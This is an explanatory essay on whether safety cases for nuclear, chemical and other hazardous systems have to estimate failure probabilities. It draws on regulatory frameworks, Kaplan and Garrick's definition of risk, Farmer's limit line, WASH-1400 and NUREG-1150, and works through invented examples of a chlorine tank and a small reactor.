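# Whether Safety Cases Must State How Likely Failures Are

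## Safety cases, probabilities and consequences

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies write safety cases for nuclear reactors, chemical works, railways, military equipment and other systems whose failure could kill many people, and a regulator reads the safety case before deciding whether the company may operate. Some of the people who write and read safety cases think they must estimate how probable a serious failure is. Others think this estimate is unnecessary if the company shows how much harm a failure could do and what safeguards are in place.

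*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces safety cases to accidents in energy, petrochemicals and transport between the 1960s and the 1980s. Safety in these industries had long meant following design rules, and after the accidents critics objected that the rules did not lead companies to work out how their own systems might fail. Buhl and colleagues would like AI developers to write safety cases too, and AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has borrowed the Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case for use with AI. Critics of safety cases warn that they can give false assurance, because an adequate one is hard to write and to review.

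### Who writes it and who judges it

Nobody may run a nuclear installation in Britain without a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). Condition 23 of the standard licence requires the licensee, the company holding it, to produce an adequate safety case. ("Licensee" here also includes companies still applying.) According to *Safety cases*, ONR's 2026 guide for its inspectors, there should be a trail from claims through arguments to evidence. A licensee might claim, for example, that the reactor's fuel will contain its radioactive products during normal operation and foreseeable faults. The argument gives the reasons for believing this, and the evidence is the test results, calculations and operating records that support those reasons.

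The licensee writes and owns the safety case. Its main readers should be the licensee's own managers, operators and maintenance staff, because the case sets the limits within which they run the plant. In *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), the regulator, ONR, announced simpler guidance meant to make safety cases working documents for the plant again, rather than paperwork that companies produce mainly to satisfy the regulatory process.

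ONR's inspectors sample the licensee's argument, looking harder where the hazard is greater, and decide whether the licensee has shown that it meets the law. They do not write a safety case of their own, so the burden of proof lies with the licensee. The starting assumption, as Buhl and colleagues put it for safety cases generally, is that the system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise. Gaps in knowledge therefore count against the licensee. If nobody knows how often a type of valve sticks, the licensee can find out, or it can assume that the valve will stick and design around it, but it cannot ask the regulator to prove that sticking valves are common.

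In its guide, ONR expects the licensee to identify significant faults together with "their likelihoods and consequences". This does not settle whether a safety case must contain a probability, because a likelihood can be expressed as a number, a band or an adjective. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft issued for consultation in July, says that inspectors should not always expect a detailed calculation of risk, so long as they have enough information to form a view.

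### What "risk" means

Risk analysts often start from three questions that Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, set out. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? The answers for any one scenario form a triplet: a description *s*, a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*. The risk is the full set of triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

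Removing the probabilities leaves a list of pairs, H = {(sᵢ, xᵢ)}, which Kaplan and Garrick call the hazard. In their example, the ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small in the liner *Queen Elizabeth*.

Kaplan and Garrick reject the common formula that risk is probability times consequence. A certainty of one death every year and a yearly 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths both multiply out to one death a year, but hardly anyone would regard them as the same risk. They prefer a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much. They also add scenario N + 1 to the list, to cover everything the analyst has not thought of. They give it a probability like the rest, using as evidence the fact that nothing of the kind has happened so far.

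In this vocabulary, a safety case without probabilities describes a hazard and its safeguards but does not state the risk. This follows from how the words are defined and does not determine what a regulator should demand. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's general workplace safety regulator, also defines risk as a likelihood combined with an effect, and holds that the idea makes no sense without both. But HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* allows the likelihood to be expressed as "negligible" or "significant" as well as "one in a thousand".

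### One tank, described four ways

Suppose a factory keeps 20 tonnes of chlorine in a tank, and the nearest houses are 400 metres away. (All the figures for this tank are invented.) The licensee could describe the tank's safety to the regulator in at least four ways.

The safety case could put a bound on the harm by stating that if the whole tank emptied at once in the worst weather, the gas could kill people up to 1.5 kilometres away, where 200 people live. In the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's glossary in *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* (2009), this is the worst case accident, and the 1.5 kilometres is its maximum consequence distance. The regulator can use the bound to decide where to forbid new houses and how many people an evacuation plan must cover. Regulators find the bound reassuring because it holds however badly the factory runs the tank, but this also means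 it is the same for a new tank as for a corroded one. If the tank were so small that a lethal cloud never got past the factory fence, the neighbours would be safe from death by chlorine at any failure rate. Here the houses lie well inside the maximum consequence distance, so it still matters how often the tank might fail.

The licensee could instead list the failures that the design withstands. It might state that no harmful quantity will escape if a filling hose snaps, the power fails or a delivery lorry hits the tank, even with one safety valve out of action. Nuclear engineers use the term "design-basis accidents" for accidents like these, which the plant must be able to withstand. The regulator would then know what the defences are and could inspect them. But it would not know how often the hose snaps, or what would happen in an accident that is not on the list, such as an earthquake that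 both splits the tank and jams the valves.

A third licensee might write that a catastrophic rupture is "remote". Paté-Cornell, an engineer who studies risk, observes that qualitative assessments generally end in adjectives like this one. The licensee can also place the rupture on a risk matrix, a grid that crosses classes of frequency with classes of consequence. Either way, the regulator learns how the licensee ranks its failures and which it would tackle first. But two engineers may use "remote" for very different frequencies. Defining the word numerically helps, for example as anything between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year. Even then, several failures that are each remote may not be remote in total. Ten separate failures, each with a frequency of 1 in 20,000 a year, have a combined frequency of 1 in 2,000 a year, which is above the "remote" band.

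Finally, the licensee could give a yearly frequency with an uncertainty range. It might say that a lethal cloud would reach the nearest houses about once in 100,000 years, and that its engineers are 90% confident that the true figure lies between once in 2 million years and once in 5,000. The engineers would typically build such an estimate from component failure rates, using fault trees and event trees, which are diagrams of how failures combine and what they lead to. The regulator can add the estimate to those for other tanks, compare it with an official limit and work out what an extra valve would achieve. The estimate does not show which defences the result depends on, or give the number of deaths, for which the regulator needs the rest of Kaplan and Garrick's curve. The ends of the range differ by a factor of 400, and the range covers only the uncertainties the engineers thought to include.

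### Probabilities, numbers and confidence

Arguments about safety cases often confuse whether an analysis includes likelihood with whether it uses numbers. In deterministic analysis, the analyst assumes that a chosen failure happens and works out whether the system copes. In probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the analyst also considers likelihood, calculating how often accident sequences occur and what harm they do. Either kind of analysis can involve numbers. In the tank example, the licensee gets the 1.5 kilometres by using the mass of chlorine, the wind speed and the lethal concentration to calculate how far the gas travels before it is too dilute to kill. That calculation is numerical but includes no probability. The statement "rupture is remote" expresses a likelihood without giving a number.

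| | In words | In numbers |
|---|---|---|
| **No likelihood** | "Two valves must fail before gas escapes through the pipe" | "A full release could kill people up to 1.5 km away" |
| **With likelihood** | "Rupture is remote" | "Once in 100,000 years" |

A regulator can ask for numbers without asking for probabilities. A safety case that lacks a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is not necessarily "merely qualitative", since it may contain several hundred pages of calculation.

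The probability of an event is also different from confidence in the argument about it. On the same evidence an engineer might be almost certain that the tank ruptures less than once in 1,000 years and only fairly sure that it ruptures less than once in 100,000. Kaplan and Garrick give the two ideas separate names. A frequency is what someone would count if the plant could run for millions of years. A probability, in their usage, is a degree of belief, which they calibrate with a lottery: to hold something with probability 0.632 is to be as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or less from a well-mixed basket of 1,000. When somebody asks how sure the analyst is of a frequency, the analyst can answer with a curve of probability spread over the possible frequencies. The tank's 90% range is a summary of such a curve. (Most safety engineers are looser with the words and call the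 frequency itself an event probability.)

Deterministic arguments need confidence as well. The claim that a barrier will stop the lorry contains no event probability, but an engineer can be more or less sure of it, depending on the tests and the quality of the concrete. ONR's draft principles refer to both the likelihood of an accident and the analysts' confidence in their assessment of it. For accidents that would release a great deal of radioactivity, or release it before people could take shelter, the licensee must show that the sequence is either physically impossible or "extremely unlikely, with a high degree of confidence".

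### How safe is safe enough

British law requires employers to reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), not to zero. The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, in which the court weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. Employers may stop reducing risk only when they can show that the sacrifice needed to reduce it further would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE considers it obviously disproportionate to spend £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees, but not to spend it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. Most real cases depend on whether the company follows established good practice, and many of the rest depend on professional judgement. HSE uses formal cost-benefit analysis when neither gives a clear answer.

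Tolerability criteria set outer limits on this balancing. Under ONR's draft, which keeps the figures from earlier HSE policy, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is unacceptable. A risk below 1 in 1,000,000 is broadly acceptable for either. A risk between these levels is tolerable only if it is ALARP.

The tank example shows how the two ideas work together and how much uncertainty can affect the decision. Someone who never leaves the nearest house runs a risk of about 1 in 100,000 a year, which is in the middle band, so the licensee has to consider improvements. Suppose that a lethal cloud would kill 20 people on average and that a better shut-off system, costing £200,000, would halve its frequency. That saves 0.0001 deaths a year, or 0.003 over thirty years. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for major chemical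 sites and since withdrawn, valued the prevention of one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices and mentioned ten as a possible upper limit on the ratio of cost to benefit. The saving is then worth about £5,000, and the licensee would have to spend up to about £50,000 to get it, so it can decline the £200,000 system. But if the true frequency is at the top of the engineers' range, once in 5,000 years, the risk is above the limit for the public, and the same guidance required action almost regardless of cost.

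A licensee can often argue ALARP in words, but to show that it meets a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year it needs at least a rough frequency, unless it can show that the harm is impossible. The status of the limits therefore matters, and it is unsettled. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* recommended that the government, not individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk. In the consultation paper that accompanied its draft, ONR (2026) proposed to rename its numerical targets "risk indicators", which would guide where inspectors spend their time. It said it would revise the framework once a government panel on tolerability had reported. Kaplan and Garrick doubted the whole notion of acceptable risk. They argued that a risk can be acceptable only when considered together with the benefits it brings and the cost of the alternatives.

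### Three positions

One position is that the licensee must estimate event probabilities, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the risk is small enough to accept. An opposing position is that the licensee may base its case on consequences and defences, showing how much harm a failure could do and what would contain it, without saying how likely the failure is. A middle position is that the licensee should estimate probabilities where it can do so usefully, and that the regulator should weigh them with deterministic analysis and engineering judgement rather than base its decision on any single figure.

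## The case for requiring probabilities

People who want every safety case to estimate event probabilities usually start from what a regulator has to decide. Their argument has four premises:

1. Anyone who permits a hazardous activity judges that some of the harms it could cause are unlikely enough to accept.
2. Nobody can check that judgement unless somebody states it.
3. Without likelihoods, a regulator cannot tell which hazards matter most or which safeguards do most to reduce them.
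4. Without likelihoods, a regulator cannot tell when the licensee has done enough.

Supporters of requiring probabilities conclude that somebody must estimate how likely serious failures are, and that the licensee should do it, since it knows the plant best and carries the burden of proof. Engineers developed this argument for nuclear reactors in the 1960s and 1970s, and the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark now make a similar demand of AI developers.

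### The premises and the replies to them

A regulator that lets the chlorine tank operate 400 metres from houses knows that the tank could empty and kill people, so it must think this improbable, whether or not it says so. Apostolakis (2003), in *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?*, makes the same point about traditional safety analysis. Engineers who install a spare pump are trying to make an accident less likely, though they do not know by how much. When they conclude that a plant poses no "undue risk", they have judged a probability without stating it, which is why Apostolakis considers "deterministic" a misnomer for such analysis. The reply is that some permits need no such judgement, such as one for a tank too small to endanger the neighbours. A regulator who simply checks for two independent barriers may also have no probability in mind.

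The history of nuclear safety gives the second premise some support. Until the mid-1970s, nuclear safety experts generally believed that severe damage to a reactor core was extremely rare and would always be catastrophic. According to Apostolakis, the first full calculation estimated that core damage would occur once in 10,000 to 100,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year), much more often than the experts had expected, and showed that many such accidents would do little harm to the public. Before that calculation, critics had no figure to dispute, only the belief that core damage was "extremely rare". Opponents reply that a very small probability can't be checked by observation either, because nobody can watch a plant for 100,000 years. A reviewer can check the inputs to the calculation, but can also check the barriers in a safety case without probabilities.

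Apostolakis supports the claim about ranking with an early study of the space shuttle's auxiliary power units. Engineers had examined how each component could fail and what would follow. They identified 313 scenarios and put 106 of them on a list of critical items. The probabilistic study then attributed 99% of the probability of losing the crew or the vehicle to 20 scenarios, two of which were not on the critical list. That list would have been little help to someone who could afford to fix only 20 problems. Opponents can reply that ranking requires only relative likelihoods, which the bands of a risk matrix can supply. But bands cannot be added together reliably, and cautious guesses can also mislead. Griesmeyer and Okrent, in *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria*, point out that if analysts exaggerate the risks of some options more than others, the decision-maker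 may choose the wrong one.

An engineer can always add another pump, so somebody has to decide when to stop. Griesmeyer and Okrent observe that good professional practice makes failures unlikely but does not eliminate them, which leaves open what rate of failure is acceptable. Past some point, money spent on safety equipment would do more good elsewhere, and eventually building the equipment creates as much risk as it removes. But a regulator can tell licensees to stop at established good practice, as British regulators mostly do, without calculating anything. Calculations can also go wrong by leaving things out. Griesmeyer and Okrent give the example of fossil-fuel plants, where building taller chimneys was a cheaper way to protect people nearby than removing more sulphur from the smoke. The sulphur then stayed in the air longer and came down as acid rain far away.

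### Farmer's limit line

F. R. Farmer, a British specialist in reactor safety, gave the argument a practical form in April 1967 at an International Atomic Energy Agency symposium in Vienna (proceedings published as *Containment and Siting of Nuclear Power Plants*). Regulators at the time commonly chose a worst "credible" accident, checked that people near the reactor would be safe if it happened, and disregarded anything worse as incredible. Farmer proposed considering accidents of every size and limiting how often each could happen.

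As Griesmeyer and Okrent describe the proposal, Farmer measured the size of an accident by the amount of iodine-131 it would release. Iodine-131 is a volatile radioactive product of fission and one of the most important in reactor accidents. He then drew a line on a graph of frequency against release, with both axes logarithmic. An accident below the line was acceptable and one above it was not. The line had a slope of −1.5, so the permitted frequency *f* for a release of size *C* was

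f = k × C^(−1.5)

where *k* is a constant that sets the height of the line. A release ten times as large therefore had to be about 32 times as rare (10^1.5 ≈ 32). If the limit had only required it to be ten times as rare, large and small accidents on the line would have contributed equally to the expected harm. With Farmer's slope, the contribution of an accident on the line falls by a factor of about three for each tenfold increase in size, so he was stricter about large accidents than simple multiplication would require. Later British papers, including one that Farmer co-wrote, changed the slope to −1 and gave up this extra strictness. Farmer also proposed an overall criterion of fewer than 0.01 premature deaths per reactor-year.

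The line is a limit and does not show how likely accidents are. Beninson and Lindell, in *Critical Views on the Application of Some Methods for Evaluating Accident Probabilities*, complain that people sometimes confuse such curves with probability distributions. Farmer's line also took no account of how many people lived near the reactor, so somebody had to work out the actual risk site by site. And it applied to each accident separately, although a hundred accidents just below the line would together be far more frequent than any one of them. Farmer expected only a few to come near it. A Canadian proposal of 1978, which Griesmeyer and Okrent also review, dealt with accidents' combined frequency by limiting the total frequency of all those that would give a nearby resident a radiation dose within a certain range. It also required the licensee to assume that any safety system would be unavailable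 at least one time in 1,000, however reliable the licensee's own calculations suggested it was.

At the same symposium as Farmer, two engineers from Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board, Adams and Stone, suggested limiting the risk to any individual to 1 in 100,000 a year. They reasoned that the yearly chance of dying already differed by more than this between England, Wales, Scotland and Ireland, and people did not seem concerned. But they did not explain how a licensee could show that its reactor met the limit, and such a limit is of little use until somebody can estimate the frequency of accidents that have never happened.

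### How a probabilistic risk assessment works

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct a study of how likely serious reactor accidents were. The study took about 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had by then taken over as regulator, published it in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually known by its report number, WASH-1400. Rasmussen's team analysed two reactors in detail, Surry 1 in Virginia and Peach Bottom 2 in Pennsylvania. Earlier attempts to calculate the reliability of engineered systems had often given failure probabilities too low to match experience, partly because the analysts had counted only hardware faults.

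To illustrate the method, suppose that a reactor's cooling circuit can leak, and that either of its two emergency pumps can then keep the core cool. If both pumps fail after a leak, the core melts.

An **event tree** starts with something going wrong, here the leak, and shows what could happen next. The tree divides at each safety system, according to whether the system works. In this reactor, it divides on whether emergency cooling works and, if not, whether the containment building holds in the radioactivity. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence, and the analyst gets its frequency by multiplying the frequency of the leak by the probabilities along the path. Each probability has to take account of what has already happened on that path. The trees for Surry contained about 130,000 conceivable sequences, but Rasmussen's team could rule out most of them on engineering grounds.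 For example, if a plant has no electricity, its electric pumps can't start, so the tree doesn't need to divide there. In one simplified tree, this reduced 128 sequences to 17.

An analyst uses a fault tree to find the probability that a safety system fails, working backwards from the failure to its causes. Emergency cooling, for example, fails if both pumps fail. The first pump fails if its motor burns out, its valve sticks, or someone has taken it apart for maintenance. The analyst continues down to events for which there are data, then combines their probabilities. Where several things must go wrong together, the analyst multiplies the probabilities if the events are independent. Where any one event would be enough, the analyst adds the probabilities if they are small.

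**Data.** Rasmussen's team did not have enough reactor experience to measure most failure rates. They took many from conventional power stations and chemical plants, and increased them for components that would have to work in hot steam and radiation. For the invented reactor, suppose that the data suggest one leak in 1,000 years and that each pump fails 1 time in 100 when needed. If the pumps fail independently, the yearly frequency of a core melt is

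1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

**Common-cause failure.** Real pumps do not fail independently, because they may share a power supply, a manufacturing defect or a mechanic. Suppose a tenth of each pump's failures come from causes that disable both pumps at once. The probability of a shared failure is then 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and the probability that both fail separately is 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. The total is about 0.00108. Multiplying this by the frequency of leaks gives one core melt in about 925,000 years. That is about eleven times as often as in the first answer, although each pump is as reliable as before.

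The same arithmetic can be used to compare safeguards:

| Emergency cooling | Frequency of core melt |
|---|---|
| Two pumps that fail independently | 1 in 10 million a year |
| Two pumps, a tenth of failures shared | 1 in 925,000 a year |
| Three identical pumps, a tenth of failures shared by all three | 1 in 1 million a year |
| Two identical pumps and a third that shares nothing with them | 1 in 93 million a year |

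A third identical pump hardly helps, because whatever disables the first two will usually disable it too. A third pump of another make, with its own power supply, reduces the frequency of failure a hundredfold. An engineer who knows nothing about probability might also prefer the different pump, but would struggle to say how much extra to pay for it.

It is hard to know what fraction of failures is shared. Rasmussen's team estimated that an earthquake of the size the reactors were built to withstand had a 1 in 1,000 chance of disabling any one safety system. A core melt would generally require two systems to fail. The chance of that was 1 in a million if the failures were independent, and 1 in 1,000 if one always went with the other. Without better evidence, the team reasonably relied on judgement rather than measurement. They took the middle of this range on a logarithmic scale, about 3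 in 100,000, and allowed for an error of a factor of 30 either way.

**Human error.** Fault trees include human errors as well as hardware failures. For example, an operator may forget a step, or a maintenance worker may leave a valve closed. Suppose the operators of the invented reactor must switch the pumps to a second water tank, and they forget 3 times in 1,000. The frequency of a core melt would rise to about 1 in 245,000 a year, and forgetting would contribute more than all the pump failures. In the real study, human error and maintenance were important in roughly half of the safety systems.

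**Uncertainty.** The analyst gives each input a range as well as a best estimate. Rasmussen's team typically used ranges whose top was 10 or 100 times the bottom, and in a few cases 1,000 times. A computer then repeatedly picks a value for every input from its range and calculates the result. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the estimate is, provided the analyst has chosen the right ranges and left out nothing important. In the two-pump example without the operators, if the shared fraction could be anywhere from 1% to 30%, the frequency could be from 1 in 5 million to 1 in 330,000 a year.

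To estimate deaths from core melts, the team combined the releases with weather records and census data, which required calculations for 140,000 combinations of release, weather and exposed population. The team produced a set of curves, one for each type of harm, of the kind that Kaplan and Garrick later recommended.

### What Rasmussen's team found

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's study put the frequency of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. The team expected the United States to have 100 reactors by about 1980, which meant a 1 in 200 chance each year of a melt somewhere in the country. But the most likely kind of melt would kill nobody. The team estimated the chance of an accident killing ten or more people soon afterwards at 1 in 3 million per reactor-year, and of one killing 1,000 or more at 1 in 100 million.

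These results contrasted with an official 1957 study, which had paid little attention to probability. That study sought an upper limit on the damage, so that Congress could provide enough insurance. According to Rasmussen's team, many people had mistaken such studies for descriptions of what a reactor accident would be like. Bad weather and a large population nearby could make an accident 100 to 1,000 times worse, but such conditions were less likely by a generally similar factor. Supporters of requiring probabilities can therefore argue that a worst-case figure given without its likelihood may frighten people unnecessarily as well as reassure them wrongly.

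The more useful findings concerned how accidents would happen. Licensing in the United States had concentrated on a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe. Rasmussen's team estimated that at Surry a large break, equivalent to a hole more than six inches across, would occur about once in 10,000 years and lead to a core melt about 3 times in a million years. A small leak, equivalent to a hole between half an inch and two inches across, would be ten times as frequent, and the emergency pumps for it were not much more reliable. Small leaks would therefore lead to a melt about 20 times in a million years, making them the largest contributor. A designer who had shown that the plant could survive the biggest break might easily have assumed that it could survive the small ones.

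After a large break, the emergency pumps first inject water from a tank. Before the tank runs dry, the operators must rearrange the valves so that the pumps recirculate the spilled water. The chance that this stage would fail depended largely on human error.

So did ordinary services such as electricity. Surry could expect to lose its outside power about once in five years. When it did, the backup system that supplies water to carry heat away from the reactor would fail about 1.5 times in 10,000, and in a fifth of cases the outside power would not return within about an hour. Multiplying these gives

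0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.000006

or 6 core melts in a million years, twice as many as from large breaks. Part of the trouble was that Surry's two reactors shared a spare diesel generator, which could serve only one of them when both lost power.

The finding that best supports quantification concerned two valves in series at the Surry reactor. They separated the reactor's cooling water, at 2,250 pounds per square inch, from an emergency system whose pipes could withstand only 600. If both valves failed, the pipes would almost certainly burst. This would cause a leak, disable an emergency system meant to deal with leaks, and let radioactivity out through a building outside the containment. One of the valves could be stuck open for years without anyone noticing. The team estimated that this accident would happen only 4 times in a million years, but it dominated the risk of a large release at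 Surry. They also calculated that testing each valve monthly would make it about 20 times less likely. Apostolakis says that traditional methods had missed this route around the containment.

A probabilistic analysis was not necessarily the only way to find these things. An engineer could notice the two valves by studying a diagram of the pipes. But building event trees led Rasmussen's team to look systematically at combinations of failures, and the team used the numbers to identify which of the many combinations deserved attention.

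### Three Mile Island and NUREG-1150

A review led by the physicist Harold Lewis found in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary. Two months later, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, which had the effect of a small leak. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

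Rasmussen's team had drawn attention to small leaks and operator mistakes, while licensing had concentrated on large pipe breaks. The team had not predicted this sequence at this plant, which had a different design from Surry, but the accident made the team's method look much more valuable, and the commission reversed its attitude towards it. Three Mile Island is evidence that the method can identify the kinds of accident that matter, but a single accident is much weaker evidence about whether 1 in 20,000 was the right frequency. The accident also showed that a limit like Farmer's can leave out something important. It released little radioactivity, but its wider effects were large enough for Griesmeyer and Okrent to suggest that safety criteria might need to cover such accidents too.

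In 1990 the commission published a successor study, NUREG-1150, which covered five plants. It analysed each plant separately and examined much more thoroughly what happens after the core is damaged, in particular whether and how the containment fails. This matters because plants with similar chances of a core melt can pose very different risks to the people outside. NUREG-1150 also used panels of experts to estimate the probabilities of physical processes that nobody had been able to measure, and carried the experts' disagreements through to the results. For Surry, the average chance that a person living nearby would die soon after an accident was about 2 in 100 million a year, well below the commission's safety goal of 5 in 10 million.

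Rasmussen later pointed out that the two studies' estimates of core-melt frequency agreed closely and that their uncertainty ranges overlapped. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but it counts for less because the second group of analysts used much the same method as the first.

### From useful to compulsory

This history shows that probabilistic analysis can find faults that other methods miss, but not that every licensee should have to do it. The people supporters cite most often are more cautious than the position they are cited to support. Rasmussen's team described quantitative techniques as another tool to help with decisions and declined to say what level of risk was acceptable, which they thought society should decide. Apostolakis insists that responsible bodies never decide on the numbers alone, and that nobody should use the results until independent experts have reviewed them.

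Supporters of a requirement can answer that a licensee has little incentive to volunteer an analysis that might reveal an expensive defect, and that the best time for the analysis is before the plant is running. Apostolakis gives an example from Tooele, Utah, where the US Army was building an incinerator for chemical weapons. Analysts working during construction found that vapour from the weapons could build up and ignite in an airlock that fed one of the furnaces. This scenario accounted for most of the risk to the workers. The builders added a vent, and the operators limited how long anything could stay in the airlock.

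Analysts cannot put a defensible number on everything, which is a harder problem for a universal requirement. Apostolakis names several weak points: operators who actively make an accident worse, software errors, design and manufacturing errors, and the organisation's safety culture. He praises analysts for refusing to give software a failure rate based on dubious assumptions, and would rely on traditional methods such as extensive testing instead. Rasmussen's team likewise found no convincing way to estimate the probability of sabotage. If a safety case had to give a probability for every serious failure, the licensee would have to invent some of them.

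Apostolakis answers critics who see no point in a highly uncertain estimate by arguing that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone does the analysis, and that people decide better when they can see it. This is a good reason to require a licensee to estimate what it can and show how uncertain the estimates are, but a weaker reason to require a figure for software failures or sabotage, where the range might run from negligible to intolerable. A regulator could still require the licensee to list what it has left out, so that nobody mistakes the total for the whole risk.

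## The case for resting on consequences and defences

For about two decades before Rasmussen's team calculated how often a core might melt, licensees persuaded regulators that reactors were safe by assuming that an accident had happened and showing that nobody outside the site would be seriously harmed. People who still prefer this approach argue that a safety case should rest on whatever the licensee can show with the most confidence. An engineer can weigh the fuel in a reactor, test a pump and measure how fast a building leaks, but cannot measure how often a core will melt. If such evidence is enough to show that the neighbours are safe, an unreliable estimate of frequency adds nothing, and a regulator who trusts it may accept weaker defences.

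This argument is easiest to make when physics limits the harm. It gets harder as the possible harm grows and the licensee has to rely on equipment to contain it.

### A reactor too small to do much harm

Suppose a university wants to run a 1-megawatt reactor with a fence 400 metres away (an invented case with realistic figures). *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles*, a rule the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed in May 2026, would let a small reactor qualify for quicker licensing if an accident would give nobody outside the site more than 1 rem (10 millisieverts) of radiation, roughly what a person receives from natural sources in three or four years. The licensee may show this with a "maximum hypothetical accident", a severe release that it assumes "regardless of probability".

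To keep the arithmetic short, the university counts only iodine-131:

1. **Inventory.** After months at 1 megawatt, the fuel contains about 9 × 10¹⁴ becquerels of iodine-131 (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second). It cannot contain much more at that power, because the iodine now decays as fast as the reactor makes it.
2. **Release.** In tests at the highest temperature the fuel could reach without cooling, no more than 1 part in 100,000 of the iodine escaped. The university assumes ten times as much, and no building to hold it in. That releases 9 × 10¹⁰ becquerels.
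3. **Weather.** On a still night the plume spreads slowly. Each becquerel released adds 0.003 becquerel-seconds per cubic metre to the exposure at the fence.
4. **Person.** Somebody stands at the fence in the middle of the plume until it has passed, breathing 0.00035 cubic metres a second. Each becquerel inhaled gives a dose of 2 × 10⁻⁸ sieverts.

Multiplying these gives

9 × 10¹⁰ × 0.003 × 0.00035 × 2 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 0.0019 sieverts

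or 1.9 millisieverts, about a fifth of the limit. The other radioactive products would use up some of the remaining margin. If the total is still below 10 millisieverts, the regulator does not need to know whether the accident happens once in a hundred years or once in a million. Frequency would matter only if accidents were so common that the doses added up.

The university's assumptions about the weather and the exposed person are already close to the worst case, so its argument depends mostly on how much iodine escapes. If all of it escaped, the dose would be 10,000 times higher, at 19 sieverts. The university therefore has to defend its claims that the fuel cannot get hotter than it did in the tests, that the factory made it properly, and that no fire or chemical reaction could break it open. Any of these claims could be wrong, even though none of them is a probability.

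A very small reactor needs no such claims. Ruzich and Sturm's *Hazard Summary Report for the Argonne AGN-201 Reactor* describes a training reactor and gives its radiation levels at a tenth of a watt. At that power, if all its iodine escaped, a person at the same fence would receive about two millionths of a sievert, less than a day's natural background radiation. A bound like this also covers sabotage and software errors, which Rasmussen's team and Apostolakis could not convincingly quantify. The main remaining worry is a sudden surge of power, which Ruzich and Sturm also analysed.

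Licensees and designers use the method for real reactors about the size of the university's. Bekker (2023), in *Maximum Hypothetical Accident Analysis for the Natura Resources Molten Salt Research Reactor*, applied it to a reactor planned for a campus in Texas. For commercial reactors, the NRC proposed adding a second limit to the dose limit, because even a large reactor could meet the dose limit if the fence were far enough away. The second limit, 10 tonnes of uranium, plutonium and thorium, restricts both the material that could escape and the heat the fuel gives off after shutdown. The large water-cooled reactors the NRC examined held roughly 70 to 150 tonnes. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57* supports judging small reactors by their consequences but objects that the mass of fuel is only a proxy for the harm.

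Supporters of probabilities can point out that a licensee that leaves them out needs more land. Under the same proposal, it could instead do the harder analysis of a "maximum credible accident", using evidence about how reliable its systems are to justify a smaller release. The NRC accepts that two identical reactors could then have fences at different distances.

### The maximum credible accident

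Large power reactors had no such bound. WASH-740, the official American study of 1957, estimated that an accident in which a large part of the radioactivity escaped could kill 3,400 people and injure 43,000. The Atomic Energy Commission could not justify approving a reactor by pointing to a worst case this severe, so it had to assume that something would hold the radioactivity in.

Licensees therefore analysed the worst credible accident, the approach that Farmer wanted to replace. According to the NRC, analysts of this "maximum credible accident" generally assumed that much of the core had melted but that the containment building was intact and leaked only as fast as its design allowed. In its 1962 guide to calculating site distances, the Atomic Energy Commission had licensees assume that all the radioactive noble gases, half the iodine and 1% of the solids left the core. They then calculated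 how much would leak from the building and how far away people had to be. Someone at the edge of the site for the first two hours was to receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body.

According to an early statement of siting policy in the NRC's records, the aim was to give everyone off the site a reasonably good chance of escaping serious injury in an "unlikely but credible" accident. The statement said that reactors of a new type belonged at isolated sites, because nobody had enough experience of them to judge what was credible. The policy therefore called for more distance where less was known, which does not require an estimate of how often accidents happen.

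Critics soon found the method hard to apply because people disagreed about which accidents were credible. Joksimovic (1970), in *Fault Analysis of Nuclear Reactors*, called it qualitative and used probabilities instead. The assumption about the containment is a more serious weakness. It lets the licensee allow for a molten core without knowing what melted it, but the calculation doesn't cover accidents that bypass the containment, such as the one Rasmussen's team identified at Surry, which begins when two valves fail.

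### Showing that the plant copes

A large reactor also has to survive many lesser accidents, which are analysed as design-basis accidents. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Design and Analysis Requirements*, part of a set of American rules for new reactors, describes how this analysis works. The licensee selects events that would exceed the dose limits if nothing stopped them, and follows each one from the first fault until the plant is stable and safe. In this analysis, the licensee may count only on equipment that it has classed as safety-related and built to the corresponding standards, so it has to ignore an ordinary pump even if the pump would probably help.

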